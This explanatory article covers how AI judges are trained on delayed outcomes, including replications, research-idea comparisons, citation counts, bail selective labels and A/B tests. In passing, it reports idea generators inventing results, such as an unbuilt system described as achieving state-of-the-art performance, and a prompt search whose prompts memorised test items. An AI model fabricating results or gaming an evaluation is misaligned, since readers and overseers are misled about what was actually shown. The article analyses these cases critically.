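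The average market price was higher than the replication rate in every project. Overall, the average price was 0.63, while 49% of the studies replicated. Replication rates varied partly because the projects chose studies and defined success differently. Rubin, in *Critical Metascience Roundup*, summarizes an argument by Devezer and Buzbas that an average rate across such different kinds of research has no stable scientific meaning. These differences are a reason for trainers to recalibrate the judge on some outcomes from each new source.

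A poorly calibrated judge can still be useful for ranking claims, for example to decide which studies to check first. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024) tried such a ranking with human traders. 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 online studies would replicate, knowing that the researchers would repeat the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12.

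### Whether one replication is ground truth

A replication can fail even if the original claim is true. Tyner and colleagues designed large studies to make this unlikely. Their median statistical power, which is the chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real, was 99.6%. But this figure assumes that the effect is as large as the original paper reported, and papers often overestimate effects.

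The median replication had 545 observations. In a simple test of a correlation, a sample of that size gives almost 100% power if the true correlation is 0.25, but only about 65% if it is 0.10, the median correlation in the replications. With a true correlation of 0.10, more than a third of replications that size would fail even though the effect exists.

False positives are rarer than false negatives in replications. If there is no effect, a test at the usual 5% level gives a significant result in the original direction 2.5% of the time. Suppose 60% of claims are true, replications detect 80% of the true ones, and 2.5% of the false ones also replicate. The replication rate would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 49%, the same as in SCORE and 11 percentage points below the share of claims that are true.

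In this example, a judge that knew exactly which claims were true would predict an 80% chance of successful replication for the true claims and 2.5% for the rest, and its Brier score would be 0.106. This kind of noise therefore cannot explain why so many models score close to 0.25. However, a judge trained on replications learns the chance that a replication succeeds rather than the chance that the claim is true. Trainers could correct for known error rates, but here the rate of missed effects depends on the true effect sizes, which nobody knows.

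The label also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 definitions and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Under the strictest, a replication succeeds only if the original effect falls within the replication's 95% confidence interval, so it can fail by finding a stronger effect. Under the most lenient, it succeeds if the original and new data combined show an effect, so the original result counts towards success. The median correlation between pairs of definitions was 0.51. A judge trained on one definition could therefore score much worse under another.

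The researchers tested several claims from some papers, and 55% of the 274 claims replicated, compared with 49% of papers. Treating each claim as a separate training example gives more weight to papers with more tested claims, and the outcomes of claims from the same paper may be related.

Researchers may also disagree about whether a new study tests the same claim. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour in the United States that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. If the replication fails, the original claim may be false, or a difference between the two studies may have affected the result. A successful replication can also mislead, because both studies may share a flaw, such as a poor measure. SCORE also tested whether other analysts could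 get the same results from the original data, and the Center for Open Science reports that the results of such tests were only weakly related to replication.

### Which studies get a replication

Of the 3,900 papers, 1,500 were eligible for replication. Researchers started work on 198 and finished 164. They chose studies partly by cost, time and available expertise, so the results may not represent the other papers. Psychology accounted for 24% of the original sample but 35% of the completed replications. Tyner and colleagues note that studies requiring more resources could be more replicable, less replicable or about the same.

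Lehmann points out that even when only some claims are checked, a proper scoring rule still rewards honest forecasts if each one has some chance of being scored. If researchers picked claims at random, a judge could also learn from a small sample without bias. But if they never repeat expensive studies, such as those that follow people for decades, the judge gets no direct feedback on them and has to generalize from cheaper ones.

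Using a judge's own scores to choose which studies to repeat can also leave its middling scores mostly untested. In the decision market, 15 of the 41 studies got no replication, and nearly all of these had middling prices, so the outcomes provided almost no evidence about any but the market's most extreme forecasts. Choosing more of the studies at random would fill this gap, but fewer of the studies with the highest or lowest prices would then be repeated.

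### A market that paid out before the results arrived

The organizers of one replication market paid traders without knowing the outcomes, because the replications took far longer than expected. Lehmann identifies this market as the one that Forsell and colleagues (2019) ran on 24 psychology studies and described in *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study*. The organizers paid traders according to the final market prices, so a contract on a study whose market closed at 0.80 was worth 0.80 tokens, whether or not the study later replicated.

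None of the participating psychologists objected, and the prices turned out to be on the right side of 50% for 18 of the 24 studies. As Lehmann notes, this is not evidence for markets designed to settle without outcomes, because the traders made their predictions thinking they were in an ordinary market.

The final prices would also have been poor training labels. They averaged 0.64, but only 46% of the studies replicated under the project's strict threshold for statistical significance. A judge trained on the prices would have learned to overestimate the chance of replication by about 19 percentage points on average, and six of its labels would have predicted the wrong outcome. Trainers who use market prices until the replications are finished should keep the original forecasts and then replace the prices with the real outcomes.

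## Judging research ideas by experimental results and citations

A judge of research ideas has to assess a project before anyone has carried it out, whereas replications test claims from finished studies. This skill has become more useful now that AI systems can propose hundreds of ideas for a single problem. Trainers have taught it using two kinds of delayed outcome, experimental results, which show whether an idea worked on particular tests, and citations in later papers, which show how much notice other researchers took of the work. Experimental results are closer to what the trainers want to know, but citations are far more plentiful.

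### Predicting which of two ideas will work better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules. They asked the models which idea would win on more benchmarks. The ideas and results came from AI conference papers, and both ideas in a pair came from the same paper's experiments because different papers often use different settings. The researchers dropped ties and pairs tested on fewer than three benchmarks.

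They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarizes earlier papers. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs from 52% to 77%. When they trained it on its own reasoning, so that it would write out its reasoning before the verdict, accuracy was only 48%, slightly lower than before fine-tuning. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound even when the verdict was right, which is another case of the credit assignment problem.

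The researchers also gave 45 pairs to 25 human experts, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority verdict was right on 22 pairs, no better than guessing, so the task is hard for people too. The model was right on 29. If the experts' and the model's mistakes were independent, that gap is about one and a half standard errors, which is modest evidence that the model is better.

The most demanding test used 35 unpublished ideas, about half from an AI system and the rest from human researchers. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, and the model got 21 right (63.6%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 80%, and random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. Halving that interval would take four times as many ideas, or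 more than 14,000 hours of work.

### How a two-way choice can start below chance

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) takes a similar approach with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The paper uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by benchmark score. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 20.13% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning.

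A starting score of 20% looks impossible for a choice between two options, since guessing should give 50%. The explanation is the scoring rule. Like Khan and colleagues in their debate experiments, the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped. They counted the answer as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. (Wen and colleagues used the same rule.)

Suppose a model knows nothing about the ideas and picks the one in first place with probability *b*. To be right in both orders, it must pick the first idea once and the second idea once, so:

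Chance of a correct answer = b(1 − b)

A model that guesses separately in each order would score 25% if it has no preference for either position and zero if it always picks the first. It would score 20.13% if it picked the same position 72% of the time. But a model that chose one idea at random from each pair and kept that choice in both orders would score 50%. Up to 30 points of the improvement could therefore come from learning to ignore the order, and the remaining 27 must come from better judgement of the ideas.

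The rule also makes scores near 50% hard to interpret. A model that gave consistent answers on 70% of pairs and was right on 74% of those would score 52%, even though its consistent answers would be right much more often than chance. Wen and colleagues nonetheless describe untrained models that scored about 50% as no better than random.

Mule and colleagues' result is also less general than it looks. They split the ideas from each period between training and testing, so the test does not measure how well the model judges ideas from years after its training data. On newer leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the model scored 45.67%, about the same as GPT-5. A version trained to reason scored 49.08% on those leaderboards and 67.49% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs.

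The training data may also reward models for picking the newer idea, which doesn't help when both ideas are new. Leaderboard scores tend to rise over time, so the newer of two methods usually wins. Most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates.

### How much of a result is noise

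Training the same AI model twice can give different scores, because the process involves random choices. If two methods have true average scores that differ by *d*, and single runs vary around those averages with a standard deviation of *s*, the better method wins a single comparison with probability:

Φ(d / (s√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *d* equals *s*, the better method wins 76% of the time, so a judge that always picked the better method would still be marked wrong on 24% of pairs. Averaging nine runs of each method would reduce that 24% to about 2%. An accuracy of 77% could therefore be close to the best possible or far below it, depending on the noise.

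Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this noise in *TasteVal*, a benchmark in which an AI model or a human expert designs experiments for a separate AI agent to program and run. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same series. They divided each prediction error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next, so an error of 1 is as large as a typical change.

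Twenty-four of the experiments were then run nine more times each with new random seeds. The spread of the results implies that a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average score would still have an error of 0.211, which is the noise floor. Predicting the last score again gives an error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. The best models' error is about halfway between 0.608 and the noise floor. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of that gap by about October 2030.

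The real floor is higher than 0.211 because the estimate leaves out differences in how the agent might program the same experiment. The models may therefore be closer to the floor than they appear.

### Predicting experiments in the natural sciences

AI experiments are unusually easy to predict from text, since their settings are in the code and earlier papers report many similar ones. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required a number or a written explanation. The models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

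The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could trust their predictions. Both rated how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

This difference matters to a laboratory choosing which experiments to run. If an expert says that 20 of 100 planned experiments have predictable outcomes, the laboratory can expect about 16 of those 20 predictions to be right and might run those experiments last. With the models' ratings, only about four of the 20 predictions would be right. Training with a proper scoring rule would directly reward a judge for learning to tell which outcomes it can predict.

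Labels of this quality are expensive. Writing and checking the questions cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert work, or about 18 hours per question, even though other scientists had already done the experiments.

### What published ideas leave out

Researchers usually publish ideas that worked and abandon those that didn't. Missing labels are especially harmful here because whether a label is missing depends on the result it would have recorded.

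Suppose 30% of new ideas beat the existing method, and researchers publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. For every 100 ideas, they publish 27 successes and seven failures, so a judge trained on these papers would learn that new ideas succeed 79% of the time. Trainers who knew the publication rates could correct the judge's odds:

Correct odds = learned odds × (share of failures published / share of successes published)

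Here the learned odds are 27/7, or 3.86. Multiplying them by 0.1/0.9 gives odds of 0.43, or a probability of 30%. But trainers rarely know how many failures went unpublished. Using a single correction also assumes that publication depends only on the result, but failures by large teams or on popular topics may be more likely to be published.

Comparing two ideas reduces the problem but does not remove it. Wen and colleagues found that their model was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won, so it had not simply learned to favor a paper's own method. However, even the losing ideas in published comparisons had usually been good enough to be published themselves. A judge that filters hundreds of AI-generated ideas will see many that are much worse.

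This bias could explain the fall from 77% on published ideas to 63.6% on unpublished ones. The fall could also be due to chance, because 77% is inside the confidence interval for the 33 unpublished pairs. The subject matter may also have contributed, since all the unpublished ideas were about prompting language models.

Records of experiments are a better source of failures than papers. TasteVal includes experiments that lowered the score, although the researchers left out those that the agent failed to program correctly. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues collected 682 public logs of AI training runs, including failed runs. They showed forecasters the first 20% of each run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest.

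The best language models predicted smooth training curves slightly better than curve-fitting software did, and noisy ones much better. In one set of related runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed by a described code change, while picking the run that was ahead at the time was right for only 46% of pairs. But no method reliably identified the runs that would fail. Including failed runs in the data fixes the bias from leaving them out, but it doesn't guarantee that the early part of a run contains enough information to predict failure.

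### Training a judge on citations

Citations require no new experiments, and databases already count them for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to train Scientific Judge, a model that uses two papers' titles, abstracts and dates to predict which has more citations.

The researchers started with 2.1 million papers from before 2025. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, because some fields cite more than others and older papers have had more time to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the two citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, a pair with 100 and 75 citations would be dropped because the difference is only 25% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics, which is 120 times as many pairs as Wen and colleagues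 had for training.

During training, the model wrote eight responses to each pair, and each response earned 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The table shows accuracy for two sizes of Qwen3 model. As before, the model had to be right in both orders.

| Test | Pairs | 4B before | 4B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
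| Citations by July 2026, papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at an AI conference | 611 | 65.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 70.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 53.1% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The larger judge did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the first test (81.6%). The training papers all came out before 2025, so the second test is a real check against later citations. The improvement also held for papers published after Alibaba released the original models, so the models cannot have memorized those papers' success.

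The tests are easier than choosing between typical papers. The citation tests used only pairs in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and the conference test compared papers that reviewers loved with papers they disliked. The gains in biology are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The test on papers from 2025 also measures only early success, because those papers were between seven and 19 months old. Suppose one paper gets 30 citations in its first year and then none, while another gets five a year for 20 years, or 100 in total. A label collected after one year would favour the first paper. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest modelling how citations build up over time.

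### ReviewGuard and its bonus for highly cited papers

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, used citations to train a reviewer of finished papers. They first taught a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate human reviews, which end in a rating from 1 to 10. They then rewarded its ratings of accepted papers according to how many citations each paper later received:

Target = citations / 5, up to a maximum of 10

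Reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target| + bonus

The bonus is 4 points if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rated it at least 7, and zero otherwise. The researchers keep the total reward between 1 and 14.

Suppose a paper will get either 20 citations, for a target rating of 4, or more than 150, for a target of 10. A rating that matches the target earns 10 points before any bonus, while a 4 when the target is 10, or a 10 when the target is 4, earns the minimum of 1. Without the bonus, the model maximizes its expected score by rating the paper 4 if the chance of more than 150 citations is below 50%, and 10 if it is above. The bonus raises the score for a correct 10 to 14 points, which lowers that threshold to 41%.

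The bonus therefore encourages the model to give high ratings to possible hits, which is useful if missing one is worse than overrating an ordinary paper. But this reward is not a proper scoring rule. In this example, an intermediate rating never earns the highest expected reward, so an editor could not use the rating to tell a 45% chance of a hit from a 95% chance.

The researchers tested ReviewGuard on papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. On the 1,000 most cited of these, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers' ratings. ReviewGuard rated 10.2% of the high-impact papers 7 or higher, while human reviewers rated 1.8% that highly.

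The design of these comparisons favours the model. All the papers in the test had been rejected, so human reviewers were unlikely to have given many of them a 7. The researchers also chose the 1,000 papers by their citations, which an editor cannot do in advance. ReviewGuard gave higher average ratings than humans at every citation level, and the 10.2% does not measure how many ordinary papers also got a 7. On the most cited accepted papers, the model still had a clear lead, with a correlation of 0.427 against 0.18 for humans, but the relationship was much weaker.

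Some of the model's successes may also come from leakage. The best-known rejected paper that it favored is MMBench, which introduced a test of AI models that read images. A 2024 conference rejected the paper, but it later received 1,618 citations. Alibaba released the underlying model, Qwen2, in June 2024, so its training data could have included papers that used MMBench.

### What citations measure

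Researchers cite papers for many reasons besides quality. A paper from a famous laboratory gets more readers, a paper on a fashionable topic is followed by more papers that might cite it, and people cite a widely used dataset every time they use it. Rasool and colleagues mention bias, self-citation and differences between subfields, but their reward doesn't adjust for any of them.

Tong and colleagues tested in two ways whether their judge relied on such cues. It never sees authors' names, but it might recognize a well-known group's style or subject. The first test used 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in a pair coming from the same computer scientist, subfield and three-month period. The second used 245 pairs that software had selected for their closely related titles and abstracts. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across the two tests and both models, so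 the judge learned more than which authors and broad topics are popular.

Both tests still use citations as the right answer. They rule out some shortcuts to predicting citations, but cannot show that the more cited paper is better. Two papers on the same topic can differ in how fashionable their methods are or how boldly their abstracts present the results. Tong and colleagues accept that their tests cannot remove every bias.

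The other results in the table are ambiguous in the same way. Tong and colleagues see the judge's improvement on online attention scores as a sign that it learned something general about what scientists value. But they note that these scores measure attention, not quality, and a judge that had only learned what attracts attention would improve on them too. The improvement on reviewers' scores is better evidence because reviewers look for flaws, although they may also like fashionable work.

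Rasool and colleagues reply that citations are still the most widely accepted quantitative measure of impact in AI research, and that they want to give editors an extra signal without replacing their judgement. This defence is reasonable for a tool that flags rejected papers for a second look, since a person then reads the paper, but it is much weaker when the judge's score is the reward for training another model.

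### Rewarding a model for ideas that should get cited

Tong and colleagues did use their judge this way, to train a model called Scientific Thinker. The model reads a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for each of eight possible follow-up studies. The smaller Scientific Judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

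Three other language models judged the ideas in pairs, voting on which would get more citations. The 30-billion-parameter Thinker beat its untrained version for 81.5% of the papers it started from, and for 83.0% when those papers were newer than the training data. Training raised its win rate against three leading models from 30.3% to 54.2%.

Well over half of this gain did not depend on the citation data. When the researchers based the reward on the untrained judge, an ordinary model guessing what gets cited, the Thinker still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the same comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement.

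The evaluation is also circular, because the Thinker trained on one language model's predictions of citations and its improvement was then measured by the votes of three other language models making the same kind of prediction. Those three models were right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but nobody had optimized those papers to win such votes.

A simple model shows why optimization can change what a citation score means. Let an idea's expected citations, on a logarithmic scale, be Q + F, where Q is its quality and F is everything else that attracts citations. Suppose Q and F are independent and normally distributed, and the judge predicts their sum perfectly. If the trainers pick the idea with the highest sum, the share of the improvement that comes from quality is:

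Share from quality = variance of Q / (variance of Q + variance of F)

If quality and fashion each have a standard deviation of 1 across ideas, picking the best of eight raises both by about 1.0. But it may be much easier for a model to change the topic and wording of its ideas than to make them better. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.3, picking the best of eight raises quality by 0.12 and fashion by 1.36. The judge is as accurate as before, but fashion now accounts for 92% of the improvement.

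An idea generator can also invent results. Scientific Judge learned from the abstracts of finished papers, many of which report what the researchers found. The Thinker writes abstracts for studies that nobody has done, so it can claim a breakthrough without evidence.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that Scientific Judge is sensitive to popular topics and to how abstracts phrase their results. Their reward model reads a research goal and an idea for reaching it, with the paper's results removed, and predicts which of five levels of citations per year the paper reached. It predicted the correct level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. When they trained an idea generator on this reward, the share of its ideas that a majority of three language models judged impactful rose from 30.66% to 51.66%.

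Giving every idea the same goal is an improvement because the generator cannot raise its reward by switching to a more popular goal. But each paper in the training data supplied only one idea for its own goal, so the reward model had little chance to learn which of several ideas for the same goal is best.

The trained generator still invented results. One of its sample ideas, a system for detecting faked faces, included a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, although nobody had built or tested the system. The evaluators judged this idea impactful, but not the two ideas from earlier versions of the generator. Approval rates varied widely between evaluators. GPT-4.1 approved 81.8% of the trained generator's ideas and GPT-5.1 approved 19.9%, though both ranked the trained generator first.

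Neither study compared its generated ideas with later citations, because researchers would have to carry out the ideas, publish the results and wait for other papers to cite them. The citation counts would also depend on who wrote the papers and which journals published them. Testing a random sample of the ideas, including some that the judge rated poorly, would be quicker. Tong and colleagues suggest testing some of their ideas in future work. Wen and colleagues' 33 unpublished comparisons could provide an even earlier check, because the experimental results are already known and a citation-trained judge could score the ideas immediately.

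## Bail decisions and product tests: outcomes that depend on the decision

If nobody tries a research idea, nobody finds out whether it works. Courts have the same problem with bail. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting whether they would come back to court. The record later shows whether a released defendant came back, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. Labels that exist only when the decision goes one way are called selective labels, and unlike censored labels, the missing ones never arrive.

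### Why released defendants are a misleading sample

Steging and Zbiegień (2026) studied 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*. Only 0.01% of the defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because of an extreme event such as escape or death. A model trained on these records without correction could learn that the defendants courts trust least are the most likely to appear.

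Leaving out the detained defendants causes a different error. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical written records, but the bail judges also notice whether a defendant's family came to the hearing, which nobody writes down. The table uses invented numbers, and its last column shows what no real court could know.

| | Defendants | Released | Released and failed to appear | Detained | Detained and would have failed to appear |
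|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family present | 600 | 540 | 54 (10%) | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| No family present | 400 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 94 (14.7%) | 360 | 126 (35%) |

A model trained on the released defendants would predict a 14.7% chance of failure for all 1,000, since their records are the same. If the court relied on that prediction and released the other 360, it would expect 53 more failures but get 126. A test on released defendants would not reveal the problem, because the model is perfectly calibrated for them. Training on more cases of the same kind would not fix it either.

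Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling the detained defendants. The next table applies each to the invented example, where the correct failure rate for the whole group is 22%.

| Method | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded labels | Detained defendants would all have appeared | 9.4% |
| Count every detention as a failure | None of them would have appeared | 45.4% |
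| Use only released defendants | Courts detain people at random | 14.7% |
| Give more weight to released defendants whose records make release unlikely | The records contain everything that affected the decision | 14.7% |
| Fill in outcomes from similar released defendants | Similar records mean similar behaviour | 14.7% |

The weighting method would work if the court had recorded who came with family. Trainers would count each released defendant with family 600/540 times and each one without family 400/100 times. This gives 60 + 160 = 220 failures, or the correct rate of 22%. But if the court had never released anyone without family, the method would fail because there would be nobody to give the extra weight to.

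In the Pennsylvania data, the choice of method sometimes affected a model's predictions more than the choice of model did. Yet for defendants with known outcomes, predictions correlated about equally with outcomes under all five methods (0.10 to 0.11). Trainers therefore can't use those defendants to find out which method is right for those whose outcomes are unknown.

### Comparing strict and lenient bail judges

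Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around this by using the fact that some bail judges release more people than others. They had 554,689 cases from New York City, where bail judges released 73.6% of defendants and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. After training a model on the released defendants, they compared it with the bail judges as follows:

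1. They sorted the bail judges into five groups by leniency, comparing only those who worked at the same courthouse at similar times. Chance largely determined which of them heard a case.
2. They took the defendants whom the most lenient group had released, who were 82.9% of its cases. All of these people have known outcomes.
3. They used the model to pick further defendants to detain, riskiest first, until the detention rate matched that of a stricter group.
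4. They compared the number of failures to appear with the number among the stricter group's cases.

The method works because a person in jail does not miss court, so the effect of detaining someone is known. It never requires a guess about what someone who stayed in jail would have done if released.

The second most lenient group of bail judges detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group, and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. With the same number of extra detentions, the model's choices would have reduced failures by 20.1%. The model could also have matched the 9.9% reduction by detaining only 2.8 percentage points more defendants. All of its extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, compared with only a third of the stricter judges' extra detentions.

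The best-known result from this work is a simulation in which the model's risk ranking decides every case. It suggests that New York could have had about 25% fewer failures to appear without jailing more people, or about 42% fewer people in jail without more failures to appear. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between bail judges because the simulation releases some people who were actually jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate those people's outcomes from the outcomes of similar defendants who were released, which is the fifth method in the table above. They report similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about information missing from the records.

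The comparison between bail judges assumes that cases are assigned at random and that, at each level of predicted risk, the people released by lenient and strict judges are equally risky on average. If the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden dangers, their skill would be counted as the model's. The method also only tests detaining more people than the most lenient group of judges did, and it provides no outcomes for the 17.1% whom that group kept in jail.

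How much this matters depends on whether bail judges notice useful things that are not in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the bail judges' own decisions. Releasing defendants in the order this model ranked them worked better than the real decisions, which suggests that the unrecorded details were mostly a distraction. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports, however, that 10% of bail judges did better than an algorithm when they overrode it, while 90% did worse. The successful judges seemed more likely to use relevant private information.

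A research funder could copy this design to train an AI judge of proposals. The funder would randomly assign proposals to strict and lenient reviewers, then use the projects that only a lenient reviewer would fund to learn about ideas that usually get rejected.

### Goals that the recorded outcome leaves out

Even if a model predicts failure to appear more accurately than a bail judge, its decisions may not be better, because the judge may also care about other things, such as violent crime and racial disparities. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the model could reduce failures to appear while also reducing violent crime rates and racial disparities in who goes to jail. They chose bail because New York law requires bail judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court. They warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing, where courts also weigh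 deterrence, retribution and remorse, which nobody measures.

Selective labels can also hide one side's losses. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses the example of small loans. If a lender approves someone who then defaults, the lender loses money and the default is recorded. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant bears most of the loss and the mistake goes unrecorded. An AI judge trained to avoid recorded mistakes would therefore learn to be too strict.

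### What a randomised trial adds

Researchers can use randomisation to find out how many such hidden mistakes a change prevents. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomise whether a loan officer gets advice from an AI system. Suppose each group handles 1,000 applications. Officers without advice approve 600 loans, of which 80 default and 520 are repaid. Officers with advice approve 700 loans, of which 90 default and 610 are repaid.

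Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of applicants who would repay. The advised officers approved 90 more of them, so they must have wrongly refused about 90 fewer. They also approved ten more applicants who defaulted. The lender can decide whether that trade is worthwhile without knowing the total number of applicants who would repay.

The trial cannot show exactly how an AI system would perform if it decided alone. For example, if the system would have approved 150 people whom the unadvised officers refused, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted. Combining data from both groups of officers can narrow this range, but some applicants will have been refused by everyone.

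Product tests, also called A/B tests, go further by randomising the decision itself. A company might show half of its visitors the current version of a web page and the other half a changed version, then compare how many buy something. No visitor sees both pages, but the company learns the average result of each, often within weeks. A court, by contrast, cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

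These tests could provide a huge number of labels. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that a platform with more than ten million monthly users typically runs from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. But most of the results are private.

### An AI judge that predicts the winning page

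Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether an AI judge can pick the winner of a product test from screenshots of the two pages. The work comes from Squoosh, which sells such predictions, but the company registered its experiments in advance and published many unfavourable results. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, voted 16 to 20 times on each test. The tests came from a marketing agency's case library.

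The changed page won 76% of the library's 337 tests with a recorded winner. Companies test changes they expect to work, and agencies like to show their successes. On libraries like this, always choosing the changed page is right about 75% to 85% of the time, without distinguishing good changes from bad ones. It would fail badly on ordinary tests, since only 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing improve their main measure.

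Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Always choosing the changed page gives a kappa of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. On 330 tests, the AI judge scored 0.141 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.248), which is only slightly better than chance.

Even this result is doubtful, because 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant difference. On the significant tests alone, kappa was 0.108, with an interval from −0.049 to 0.264. Dooskin argues that the judge agreed more with the unreliable labels because the model's judgments and the agency's reflect the same conventional wisdom about web design. This is plausible, but the gap between 0.141 and 0.108 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

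The attempts to improve the judge mostly failed:

- A model that cost 2.8 times as much, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about the same on 159 tests (0.178 compared with 0.214).
- Rewriting the instructions did not reliably help. One automated search for better instructions produced prompts that had memorized the identities of test items, a form of leakage.
- Real screenshots worked no better than reconstructed pages.
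- Knowing which types of change usually win was almost useless, with a kappa of 0.015.

Fifteen practitioners with at least two years of experience did no better. They judged 50 tests with significant results, half of which the changed page had won, and were right 48.5% of the time. They agreed with one another (kappa of 0.53 between pairs) much more than with the outcomes. So did the AI judges, whose verdicts mostly stayed the same when the model or the instructions changed (kappas of 0.74 to 0.88 between versions). By the formula for related questions in forecasting tournaments, 16 votes from one model contained about as much information as two independent votes.

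The experiments did not include fine-tuning a model on outcomes, so the results don't show that such training would fail. Wen and colleagues' judge of research ideas was also close to chance before it was trained on 6,000 pairs. But a library of 337 tests is probably too small for a similar attempt, and screenshots may not contain enough information.

### What abstaining achieved

The one encouraging result came from letting the judge abstain unless the margin was at least 60% of its votes, such as 16 to 4. It then answered 49% of the tests. On the significant tests among these, kappa was 0.311, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.555. But Dooskin looked at four settings, and only this one had an interval that excluded zero, so some of the improvement may be due to luck in choosing the setting.

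A test registered in advance did not confirm it. This used 109 other tests and a stricter rule, which required all the votes to agree. The judge answered 33 of them and was right on 25, or 75.8%. The changed page had won 31 of the 33, so always choosing it would have been right 93.9% of the time. The judge had picked the original page six times, wrongly each time, and missed both of the original page's real wins. Chance agreement was 78.0%, which gives:

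κ = (0.758 − 0.780) / (1 − 0.780) ≈ −0.10

Only 33 answers are weak evidence that abstaining doesn't work, and Dooskin estimates that a proper test needs at least 140 unanimous verdicts. The result is still a good reason not to treat consistency as accuracy. On 31 tests, the judge was unanimous in both this run and an earlier one, and its verdict was the same both times.

### The surrogate index

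Product tests have their own problem with delay. A company may care about how many customers it will have in six months, but most tests end within a few weeks. A surrogate index predicts the late outcome from several early measurements. Analysts first learn the relationship from people whose late outcomes they already know:

f(s) = average late outcome among people with early measurements s

They then apply *f* to everyone in the new test and compare the two groups:

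Estimated long-run effect = average f(s) with the change − average f(s) without it

For example, suppose each extra visit in the first week is associated, in past data, with three extra visits over six months. If a new design raises first-week visits by 0.2 per person, the index predicts 0.6 extra visits per person over six months.

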